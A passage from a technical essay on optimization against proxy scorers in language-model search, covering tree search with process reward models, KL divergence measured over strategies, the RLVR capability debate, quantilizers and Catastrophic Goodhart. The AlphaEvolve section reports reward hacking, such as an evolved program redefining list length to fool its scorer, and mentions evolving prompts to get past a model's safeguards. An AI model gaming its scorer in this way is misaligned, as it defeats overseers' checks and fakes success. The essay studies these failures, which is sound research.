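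These results don't confirm the formula for n̂. Dalal and colleagues did not estimate Δ or σ from their data. They inferred the best widths, 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model, from the accuracy figures that the formula was meant to explain. They stopped at a width of 4 because a single run on one subject took about a week on one GPU, so they did not find the width at which the better scorer stops helping. The analysis also covers only one selection step, while their searches had up to 24. A correct path has to be kept at every step, and the scorer's errors on successive steps of the same path may be related.

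They also suggest a diagnostic that needs no gold score, the margin between the two best candidates. In one subject, this margin was less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections by perplexity, which they interpret as near-random selection. In one case the search dropped the correct path over a difference of 0.009. Small margins justify a closer look, but they are ambiguous because two equally good steps also have similar scores. The same study lists cases where a single sample was right, the wider search was wrong, and the wrong path had the higher score. This is weak evidence of a misleading scorer, since a search over more candidates tends to return higher-scoring paths whether they are right or wrong.

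### Tree search with a process reward model

A gain over a single sample doesn't show that guiding the search step by step was worthwhile, because best-of-n also improves on a single sample. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared guided tree search with best-of-n on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using one 7-billion-parameter model and its matching process reward model. The gold score was whether the final answer was right.

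| Method | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.8–71.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Best of 6 candidates at every step | 71.6 |
| Best of 20 candidates at every step | 71.2 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0–48.1 |
| At least one of 8 samples is right | 79.8 |

No tree search beat best-of-8, although the tree searches generated considerably more text. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were statistically indistinguishable from best-of-8. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree, did far worse.

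Two of these comparisons show the gap. Choosing among 20 candidates at each step instead of 6 selects more strongly on the proxy, but it did not improve accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that keeps sampling next steps until the expected gain in process score no longer justifies the compute for another sample. Its accuracy was 70.5 to 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8. The last row of the table suggests that the scorer was the cause. For nearly 80% of problems, the model had written a correct solution among its eight samples, so accuracy could have been 7 points higher if the scorer had recognized it.

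The scorer was also less reliable early in a solution, where tree search depends on it most. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. If both were normally distributed, selecting for a score one standard deviation higher would raise expected quality by 0.5 standard deviations at the end but only 0.37 at the earlier step. Best-of-n uses the score only on finished solutions, while beam search uses it at every step and cannot recover a correct path after dropping it. Monte Carlo tree search did comparatively well, which Cinquin and colleagues attribute to its reliance on the scores of completed solutions.

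The correlation was also higher on the two problem sets that the scorer's training had covered than on the others. These results come from one scorer and one model, and the researchers expect the same failure only for scorers with similar weaknesses. The results are compatible with the gains Dalal and colleagues measured, because Dalal and colleagues compared beam search with a single sample, not with best-of-n.

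### Exploits in AlphaEvolve runs

In evolutionary program search, the scorer is usually a piece of code, and the gap often comes from programs exploiting it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The paper describes reward hacking, also called specification gaming, as a frequent failure but doesn't count the cases.

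In one experiment, the evolved program created a new type of list and changed how its length was computed. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scoring code, but in Python an object's type determines what the standard length function returns. A scorer that measures the length of a program's output can therefore run code that the program supplied.

The interface included a language model that checked each new experiment for known loopholes before the search began. The mathematicians found it useful, but exploits still appeared during the runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Participants looked at a program's constructions, or pictures of them, more than at its code, which could exceed a thousand lines. In effect, the mathematicians were the gold scorers. After finding an exploit, they typically changed the scoring function and started again,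 and some learned how to state what they wanted only by doing this.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports two different sources of a gap. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. One large run generated about 2,500 designs and scored them by their errors on validation data. On separate test data, the best designs closed about half the distance between the starting design's performance and the best achievable performance, but they improved less than on the validation data. The researchers believe much of the early progress came from lucky random seeds, the arbitrary starting values for training a probe. This is the regressional effect, and averaging over several seeds reduced it.

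The second gap arose when the researchers evolved prompts to get past a model's safeguards. The scorer counted a missing response as a success, so the prompts that grew long enough to crash the server scored well. Averaging over repeated runs would not have helped, because the crash happened reliably. The researchers had to make the scorer count a missing response as a failure. They recommend starting with small runs and tracking measures that the search doesn't optimize, because a difference between these and the optimized score shows where to look for a fault.

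Unusual text was not a reliable sign of a fault in these runs. Late in the search for probes, the programs contained odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the researchers think was probably because a prompt had asked the model for crazy ideas. The list that reported a false length and the scheduling program that left out nearly all its transactions had faults in their behavior, which a comparison with a better score exposes even when the code looks ordinary.

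### Using the gap as a measure

The gap reflects what people care about better than any distance from the base model does, because it includes a judgement of the result. However, it can widen while the output keeps getting better, as it does when the proxy is the gold score plus normally distributed noise. In the three-program example, best-of-2 raises the proxy score by 0.33 and the gold score by only 0.06, which is still an improvement. The warning sign is a gold score that falls as the search gets stronger, and detecting it requires measurements at several search strengths.

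The two scores also need a common scale. A natural choice is to convert each to a quantile among the base model's answers, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* does. A proxy that ranks answers exactly as the gold scorer does then has no error, whatever its units. For best-of-n, the average proxy quantile is n/(n+1), so an experimenter has to measure only the gold quantile. The paper also bounds the average gold quantile by 0.5 + √(KL/2). Since a quantile can't exceed 1, this bound is uninformative above half a nat, which best-of-n passes at n = 4. Quantiles also hide the size of a failure, because a dull answer and a disastrous one can both be in the bottom 1%.

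A harder problem is that the gold scorer may itself be wrong. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they could measure the gap between two scorers but not the gap between the gold scorer and what people intended. Their example is a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. If the gold judge is given the same misleading camera view, the gold score rises with the proxy score and the gap stays small. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble each other, so a second one may share the proxy's mistakes. A different kind of check, such as a proof, a physical test, or an expert's inspection of the construction, is more informative. Even a correct final answer to a mathematics problem can come from faulty reasoning.

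Another limit of the gap is that experimenters can compute it only after the search has produced something to judge. This is a minor problem for best-of-n, because gold scores for one pool of answers give the whole true-score curve for smaller n, and the experimenter can then choose an n before the peak. Sequential searches can't reuse outputs this way. A beam of width 2 follows different paths from a beam of width 4, so each width needs its own runs. In a long evolutionary run, someone can judge the best program at intervals, but the search may find an exploit early and then fill the database with programs descended from it.

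Each use of the gold score to guide the search weakens it as a check. If a developer tries twenty scoring functions and keeps the one with the best gold score, the gold score has become a target, and some of that function's agreement with it is luck. Kramár and colleagues kept their test data separate from the validation data for this reason, and a gold scorer needs the same protection for its final scores to be meaningful.

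## Is a solution new in its wording or in its approach?

To tell whether a search has moved to solutions the base model rarely produces, we need a measure that compares solutions. A gold score measures only how good an output is, and both ordinary and strange solutions can score well. KL divergence and surprisal compare texts token by token, and the wording can change a lot while the solution stays the same.

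*ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics problem about running speeds. One sampled solution opens by defining average speed as total distance over total time. Another opens by saying that we need to divide the distance by the time to find the average speed. The two steps take the same approach but share few word sequences, so a token-level measure treats them as different outputs. Such a measure can also miss a new approach. Suppose the base model starts a proof with "Assume the opposite" one time in 20 and continues fluently from there. Choosing this unusual plan lowers the log-probability of the output by about 3 nats, far less than the spread of about 14 nats among ordinary 200-token answers in the earlier example.

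### KL divergence over strategies

One remedy is to sort all possible answers into groups that each use one strategy, and to compare how often the search and the base model use each group. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in it, which is how *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) defines the probability of a cluster of answers with the same meaning. With Q(C) for the search's probability of group C and P(C) for the base model's, the divergence over strategies is

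KL over strategies = Σ_C Q(C) · ln[ Q(C) / P(C) ].

It can never exceed the divergence over texts. For a text y in group C, q(y) is Q(C) times the probability of y within the group, and p(y) splits the same way. The log of the density ratio is therefore a sum:

ln[ q(y)/p(y) ] = ln[ Q(C)/P(C) ] + ln[ q(y|C)/p(y|C) ].

Averaging both sides over the search's outputs gives

KL over texts = KL over strategies + Σ_C Q(C) · KL( q(·|C) ‖ p(·|C) ).

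The last term averages the divergences within the groups. None of these can be negative, so the divergence over strategies is at most the divergence over texts. This is the data-processing inequality applied to replacing each text with the name of its strategy. The last term is the part of the drift that comes from wording and other details the grouping ignores.

The two parts can differ greatly. Suppose one search always returns the same saved text, which has a surprisal of 100 nats under the base model and uses an approach that the base model takes with probability 0.6. A second search always uses an approach that the base model takes once in 10,000 answers, but varies its wording as much as the base model would. A third always returns the same saved text, which uses that rare approach.

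| What the search returns | KL over texts (nats) | KL over strategies (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed text, common strategy | 100 | 0.5 |
| Varied texts, rare strategy | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| One fixed text, rare strategy | About 109 | 9.2 |

When drift is measured over texts, the first search has drifted more than ten times as far as the second, even though it only repeats the base model's usual approach. The first and third searches have drifted almost the same distance by this measure, and only grouping the texts by approach shows the difference between them.

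Strategies are also easier to count than texts. An experimenter can label a few hundred outputs from the search and from the base model by strategy, then compare how often each strategy appears. The earlier lower bound from a yes-or-no property is the same calculation with two groups. If a strategy never appears in the base model's sample, its probability under the base model is still unknown. The limit on best-of-n also applies to strategies, so best-of-n can make a strategy at most n times as likely as it is under the base model.

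### Grouping by meaning

The calculation needs a rule for when two answers use the same strategy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a well-tested one in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller network trained to detect implication. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They sampled ten answers per question and computed the entropy over clusters. High entropy means that the answers often differ in meaning, which suggests the model is making them up.

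Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, the entropy over clusters predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy over texts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Grouping the texts into clusters removed variation in phrasing that was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong.

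The clusters were sometimes too fine. When asked when a television company launched its digital service, the model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The method treated these as different answers and reported uncertainty, though the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking. Longer texts were harder to cluster because two biographies of one person can agree on some facts but otherwise cover different ones, so Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and tested them one at a time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that clustering by mutual implication and clustering by embedding agreed about equally well with a person's groupings of the same answers.

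Mutual implication groups answers by what they claim, but a strategy is usually a method of reaching a claim. A rule that compares only conclusions would group a proof by induction with a proof by contradiction of the same theorem.

### Grouping by embedding distance

An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text by a network trained to give similar texts similar lists. Hooper and colleagues used embeddings inside a tree search for mathematics problems. At each step, their software embeds the latest step of every partial solution, clusters the embeddings with a fixed distance threshold, and favors selections that cover many clusters. They do this to drop rephrasings of the same step and save the memory that each separate branch uses.

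With a 34-billion-parameter model and 256 branches, Hooper and colleagues' search answered 52.8% of problems correctly, compared with 52.0% for the method it builds on, and reduced memory use by a factor of 1.8. Most of this reduction came from a simple penalty on the number of branches, since the factor was still 1.7 without the clustering, at the same accuracy. Clustering raised the factor from 1.3 to 1.5 at 64 branches but lowered it from 1.3 to 1.2 at 16 branches. These results are weak evidence that the clusters corresponded to different approaches. Hooper and colleagues call their choice of similarity metric arbitrary, and the distance threshold affects the number of clusters as much as the embedding does.

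### Grouping by what a program does

Programs, unlike prose, can be run, so an experimenter can compare how they reach an answer. Comparing final outputs isn't enough, since all correct programs for a problem give the same ones. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) describes a method by Zhang and Lu that runs two programs and checks how well their intermediate states line up. Jangra and Muresan consider it precise but limited to problems whose intermediate steps have a structure that software can compare.

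Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods, uses a version of the idea that takes less work. Its designer picks a few measurable properties, called behavioural descriptors, and the software keeps the best program found for each combination of their values, called a cell. For the graph-writing task, the descriptors could be the program's running time and the largest number of edges that meet at one point. An experimenter could use the cells as groups and measure base-model samples in the same way to calculate a divergence over cells. The result would cover only the chosen properties. For example, program C would share a cell with legitimate programs if running time were the only descriptor, but it would have a separate cell if the number of edges printed more than once were also a descriptor.

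### Grouping by judgement

A person or a language model can also decide directly whether two answers are the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names is the same story. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100.

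They then had each of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 answer 1,100 open-ended prompts ten times. GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers out of ten on average, and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.0. The smallest model tested, with about a billion parameters, gave 6.7. A large model's ten different texts may therefore contain only two or three ideas, so the distribution over texts could drift a lot without any drift over strategies.

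These counts depend on the classifier. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing class and assigns it to the first match. If the classifier wrongly matched 21% of differing pairs, and its errors were independent, it would recognize a new idea as new against five existing classes only 31% of the time (0.79⁵). Missed matches would instead inflate the count by creating spurious classes.

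Jangra and Muresan studied algorithms instead of ideas. They collected C++ solutions people had submitted to programming contests and asked six commercial language models to grade how much the solutions in each pair differed. On 100 random pairs, the models mostly agreed about which pairs were more alike, with an average AUROC of about 0.85, but disagreed about where "a variation" ends and "a distinct algorithm" begins.

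Because grading every pair this way would cost too much, the researchers trained an embedding model on some of the grades. They used its similarities to compute a Vendi score, the effective number of different solutions, which is 1 if all solutions are identical and n if all n are completely dissimilar. The human solutions to a problem scored 14.3 on average, while 50 samples from the most varied of 24 models scored 4.8. However, the human solutions came from many different people, while the samples came from a single model with a single prompt. The embedding model also matched the six graders only moderately, with an AUC of 0.727.

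Prompting made a large difference. At a sample size matched to the human solutions, pooling ordinary samples from all 24 models gave a score of 6.7. Asking just one of those models, Gemma 4 31B, for a solution different from the ones it had already written gave 8.8. No scorer guided the sampling, so an evolutionary search's prompts could shift the mix of strategies even in a neutral run. However, those prompts usually ask for a better program rather than a different one.

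A Vendi score measures variety, not drift. A search that always returns the same algorithm has a score of 1, whether that algorithm is rare or common.

### Games, where a move is already a choice of strategy

Board games avoid the problem of paraphrase because a move can't be reworded. The probability of a move therefore reflects only the choice of move. The best-known example is the 37th move of the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's developers later wrote, in a statement reproduced on the website History of Information, that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human.

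That corresponds to 9.2 nats for a single move. The probability is a model's estimate rather than a count from human games, since almost every mid-game position in Go is new. On Google Arts & Culture, a Go player attributes the estimate to AlphaGo's own calculations. Google DeepMind says AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games, and the estimate presumably comes from a network trained on them. The estimate's accuracy for such rare moves is hard to check.

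A low probability is also less remarkable when there are many options. About 325 points are empty at move 37. If the network gave nearly all of them a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human would still play one of these moves in about 3% of such positions. The same statement also gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Both moves were excellent, but a network that learned from human play would also give a very low probability to a blunder no expert would make. A low probability therefore doesn't show whether a move is good or bad.

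In games, researchers can also vary the strength of a search and check how human its choices remain. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, ran Monte Carlo tree search on top of networks that imitate human players. The exploration constant sets the weight of the search's built-in KL penalty, so a smaller constant lets the search drift further from the network. The table shows how often the search's first choice matched the move a person made, with 50 rollouts per move.

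| Exploration constant | Chess, players rated 1900–1999 (%) | Go, professionals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.5 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 points. A moderate search made the program both stronger and better at predicting human moves. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the network without search and still predicted human moves better than it did. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to strong players planning ahead, which the network alone imitates badly. Only the weakest penalty in the table made predictions worse than no search.

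The trade-off was more visible in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at once. Jacob and colleagues wrote a search that maximizes the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from an imitation network. With λ = 0.1, the search predicted human moves about as well as the network and scored 1.4 times as much as the network when playing against it. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves less well than the network, but still beat searches without a penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in prediction accuracy.

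In the chess and Go results, search moved away from the network's choices and towards those of the people the network was supposed to imitate. Drift can therefore be a misleading sign of strangeness, because a base model captures ordinary solutions imperfectly and some drift from it can correct its mistakes.

### Can training find solutions outside the base model's reach?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), software checks a language model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether models trained this way find new approaches to problems. RLVR changes the model instead of searching with it, but the main test in this dispute applies to any search. When the trained model solves a problem, experimenters sample many answers from the base model to see whether it can solve the problem too.

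The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample succeeds with probability P, pass@k equals 1 − (1−P)ᵏ. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models were ahead with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised the one-sample success rate from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

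Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models. Their main evidence is a count of solved problems, but a base model can solve a problem by a different route from the trained one. To examine the paths themselves, they generated 16 answers to each of two competition problems with the trained model and computed the answers' perplexity under the base model. The perplexity was low, in the range typical of the base model's own answers.

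An answer can have low perplexity whether its plan is familiar or very rare, and strategy-level measures are meant to fix this weakness in the perplexity test. Suppose a trained model's 2,000-token answer rests on one idea that the base model would produce once in 10,000 attempts. That idea adds 9.2 nats to the total surprisal, which raises the perplexity by less than half a percent.

Some replies question whether the base models really solved the problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and proposes counting a success only if a second model also accepts the reasoning. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32, because a larger k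 gives a model more chances to reach the answer through flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved in two benchmarks, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems in the first and 5 of 6 in the second. They also found that base models had the same advantage in programming, where a program rarely passes all its tests by luck. Lucky answers may explain part of the base models' advantage, but probably not all of it.

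Other replies present problems that only the trained model solved. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images had to find paths through mazes. The base model failed the harder ones in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns. The paper infers that valid paths were effectively absent from the base model. For a single maze, however, 512 failures show only that the success rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Training that raised the rate from 0.5% to 10% could produce the same results.

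*The Invisible Leash* (2025) found gains and losses in the same models. One trained model solved 48 questions on which its base model had no verified success, but across the six pairs of models compared, more questions were solved only by the base model than only by the trained one. On a leg-counting task, the trained model was right 28% of the time with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and the trained model 30%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and also found both gains and losses. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The overall decline therefore seems to depend partly on which problems the model is repeatedly trained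 on.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports a pass@256 above the base model's for three model families. This is a different case because the training includes guidance from a teacher on the hardest examples, and Yue and colleagues already accepted that a model can learn new approaches by imitating a stronger one.

Whether this counts as a new approach depends on how one describes a solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves skills the model already has until long chains of them become feasible. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time. The base model could already produce every step, but 1,024 samples from it would almost certainly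 contain no complete solution. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right about different stages of training, because training first favours solutions the model already finds easily and later, if it continues long enough, makes unlikely ones more probable.

A language model sampled without cut-offs gives every text some probability, so "outside the base model's reach" is meaningful only for a stated number of samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) criticizes pass@k on related grounds because, as k grows, it records only whether a model's chance of success is above zero. The paper instead reports the share of problems that a model solves at least a given fraction of the time. An evaluation of a search would similarly report the base model's estimated probability of producing the strategy found, or an upper limit if the strategy never appeared in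 the base model's samples.

Few of these studies count strategies. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) states that its theoretical model leaves out problems with several families of correct solutions. Jangra and Muresan come closer. For each problem, they took two human solutions with different algorithms and checked whether ten samples included a match for both. For 274 problems where the two solutions differed in their overall approach, ordinary samples from Gemma 4 31B covered both 28% of the time, samples written to differ from earlier ones did so 61% of the time, and ten other human solutions did so 70% of the time. Changing the prompt, without further training, was therefore enough for the model to produce many approaches that were missing from its ordinary samples.

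### Who chooses the groups?

The divergence over strategies depends on how the person measuring it groups the answers. If all answers are in one group, the divergence is zero for every search, and if each text has its own group, it equals the divergence over texts. Splitting a group can raise the divergence but never lower it.

Jangra and Muresan's test set contains 1,000 pairs of human solutions that automatic graders had selected as algorithmically different. The researchers also labelled each solution with its general approach (such as simulation), its techniques and its data structures. The general approach alone distinguishes only 428 of the pairs. Adding techniques raises that to 708, and adding data structures raises it to 920. In the remaining 80 pairs, both solutions have the same labels in all three categories.

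A coarse grouping is most misleading when it puts an exploit in the same group as legitimate solutions. In the three-program example, best-of-16 returns the defective program C in 81% of runs, and its divergence from the base model, measured over texts, is 1.62 nats. The results below show the effect of sorting the three programs into two groups.

| Grouping | KL over strategies for best-of-16 (nats) |
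|---|---|
| C separate from A and B | 1.42 |
| A separate from B and C | 0.91 |
| B separate from A and C | 0.03 |

The last grouping would be natural if A and C both listed their edges one by one and B built its graph from a formula. The measured drift is then almost zero, although four outputs in five are defective. The same could happen with the evolved scheduling program that left out 297 of 300 transactions, because a label such as "greedy algorithm" might fit it as well as it fits a program that schedules all 300.

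To produce the first row of the table, a person has to know that duplicated edges matter, and anyone who knew that could have corrected the scorer instead. The groupings most likely to reveal an exploit are therefore the ones people think of after finding it.

Choosing groups after seeing the outputs creates the opposite error, because defining an output's strategy narrowly enough can make it seem as improbable as the exact text. An experimenter can avoid this by forming the groups on one batch of outputs and measuring frequencies on a fresh batch. If the labels run from coarse to fine, as Jangra and Muresan's do, the experimenter can report the divergence at each level instead of picking one.

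Mistakes in labelling do less harm than a bad choice of groups. If a classifier labels each answer by itself and treats search outputs and base-model samples alike, the data-processing inequality applies to the labelling. The true divergence between the two sets of labels is then a lower bound on the divergence over texts, even if some labels are wrong. A judge who knows which answers came from the search can break the bound by labelling them differently.

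A group for answers that fit no known strategy also helps. If 1% of base-model samples and 40% of search outputs fall into this group, the search is producing something the measurer didn't foresee, and a person can look at those outputs first. But an exploit that looks like a standard solution would still get the standard label.

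## Does any measure put a limit on specification failures?

A measure of drift can be useful even if it can't be used to identify failures, as long as it puts an upper limit on how often a search returns one. For a given prompt, let A be the set of answers that score well but fail the intended goal, and let p(A) be the chance that a single draw from the base model is in A. In the three-program example, A contains only program C, and p(A) is 0.1. The density ratio and the KL divergence can each be combined with p(A) to give an upper limit on q(A), the chance that the search returns a failure.

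### Limits from the density ratio and from KL divergence

Suppose a search makes no answer more than R times as likely as it is under the base model. Then q(y) ≤ R·p(y) for every answer y in A, and adding up these inequalities gives

q(A) ≤ R · p(A).

For best-of-n, R is n. If the base model fails once in a million draws, best-of-60,000 fails in at most 6% of runs, regardless of the scorer or the type of failure.

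KL divergence gives a much weaker limit. The derivation starts from the earlier lower bound on KL divergence for a yes-or-no property, which here is whether an output belongs to A. Writing a for q(A),

KL ≥ a · ln[ a / p(A) ] + (1−a) · ln[ (1−a) / (1−p(A)) ].

The right-hand side contains the term −(1−a)·ln(1−p(A)), which is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. What remains is a·ln(1/p(A)) minus the entropy of a yes-or-no variable, which is at most ln 2. Rearranging gives

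q(A) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln( 1/p(A) ).

With a KL divergence of 10 nats and a base-model failure rate of one in a million, the limit is 10.69/13.82, or 77%. Best-of-60,000 has the same divergence but can fail in at most 6% of runs. A better proof could barely lower the KL limit, because some distribution with a divergence of 10 nats does fail 76% of the time. It returns a random member of A in 76% of runs and an ordinary acceptable answer in the rest.

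Making failures rarer in the base model lowers the KL limit only slowly, because that limit depends on the logarithm of p(A). If the base model fails once in a billion draws instead of once in a million, the KL limit falls from 77% to 52%, while the limit for best-of-60,000 falls from 6% to 0.006%. When p(A) is one in a million, KL divergence alone guarantees a failure rate below 1% only if it stays under about 0.08 nats, and even best-of-2 can reach 0.19 nats.

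The average density ratio gives a limit between these two. Let R̄ be the average of q(y)/p(y) over the search's outputs, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. Writing q(y) as the product of q(y)/√p(y) and √p(y), and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum over A, gives

q(A) ≤ √( R̄ · p(A) ).

The table shows all three limits for best-of-60,000 and for the earlier blockwise search with 16 blocks and four candidates per block, again with a base failure rate of one in a million.

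| What is known about the search | Best-of-60,000 | Blockwise best-of-4, 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 77% | 79% |
| Average density ratio | 17% | 75% |
| Largest density ratio | 6% | No limit |
| Full distribution of density ratios | 5.8% | 34% |

The largest density ratio gives no useful limit for the blockwise search. The full tree has 4¹⁶ leaves, or about 4.3 billion, and multiplying that by a base failure rate of one in a million gives a number far above 1. The KL limit is more informative unless the base model fails less than about once in ten billion draws.

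The last row comes from a calculation specific to these searches. If u₁ to u₁₆ are the score quantiles of the chosen blocks, the density ratio of a whole answer is 4¹⁶·(u₁·u₂·…·u₁₆)³. The worst possible failure set consists of the answers with the largest product of quantiles. The negative logarithm of that product follows a gamma distribution, and the search divides its mean by four. A set of such answers with a base probability of one in a million has a 34% probability under the search. Knowing how a search selects can therefore give a much better limit than any single number that summarizes its drift.

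Measures from the other sections offer less. Average surprisal is an upper bound on KL divergence, so it can replace KL divergence in the KL limit, but at 100 nats that limit is useless. An equivalent sample count matched on tokens gives no limit, because 64 blocks of text can have a density ratio in the billions. KL divergence over strategies gives a limit, often a lower one, but only if A is a union of whole groups, so that no failure shares a group with a legitimate solution. With a strategy divergence of 0.5 nats and a base model failure rate of one in a million, that limit is about 9%.

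### Quantilizers

The density-ratio limit is the reasoning behind quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

*When to use quantilization* defines a 0.1-quantilizer as a procedure that ranks the options in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top tenth. This makes each option in the top tenth ten times as likely and rules out the rest. Rewind-and-repeat does exactly this when its threshold is the score that a tenth of plain answers reach.

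Limiting the density ratio also limits expected harm. If c(y) is the harm from output y and is never negative, multiplying q(y) ≤ R·p(y) by c(y) and summing over all outputs shows that the search's expected harm is at most R times the base model's. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of its base distribution, even if nobody knows which strategies are dangerous. If a strategy drawn from the base distribution causes a billion-dollar crash one time in a million and otherwise does no harm, the base distribution's expected harm is $1,000 per decision and the 0.1-quantilizer's is at most $10,000.

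The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. *When to use quantilization* assumes that a teacher may leave some possible failures out of a reward function, but not the mistakes the teacher often makes. This assumption may be reasonable for an expert whose demonstrations form the base distribution. It is less obviously so for a language model, because the person who writes the scorer did not write the model's training data and may not know which mistakes the model often makes.

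Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses separately at each of 16 steps, it can make a sequence of choices up to 10¹⁶ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If it chooses one complete plan instead, the factor is at most 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that computes the resulting policy in polynomial time, so this isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

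### Vanishing divergence and unlimited proxy reward

KL divergence gives no comparable limit on expected cost. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, yet no more true value than the base model. They study reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the theorem is about distributions over finished texts, so it also applies to search.

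The theorem treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error. It requires the proxy score to be heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of the score exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The score must also have a finite average and depend only on the finished text.

Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The base model then makes an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers, and such errors average 1,500. A policy that returns such an answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average proxy score by about 15, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.15 nats. If the threshold is raised to 100,000 and the frequency is cut to 0.01%, the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats.

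Making answers that score above t appear with probability c/t adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence from the base model is then roughly (c/t)·ln(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the base model's chance of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. If the probability of these answers shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t, the average score grows without limit and the divergence still goes to zero.

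The proof doesn't need the error and the true value to be independent, but it does need the true value to be light-tailed to show that the true value doesn't improve. As the KL divergence vanishes, the average of a light-tailed quantity must return to its value under the base model. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimized policy is only about as good as the base model.

The same construction is more worrying when applied to harm instead of the proxy score. If the harm from the base model's outputs is heavy-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can cause arbitrarily large expected harm. In the 0.15-nat example, the policy makes the rare answers ten million times as likely. Best-of-2 has a slightly larger divergence of 0.19 nats but can at most double the expected harm.

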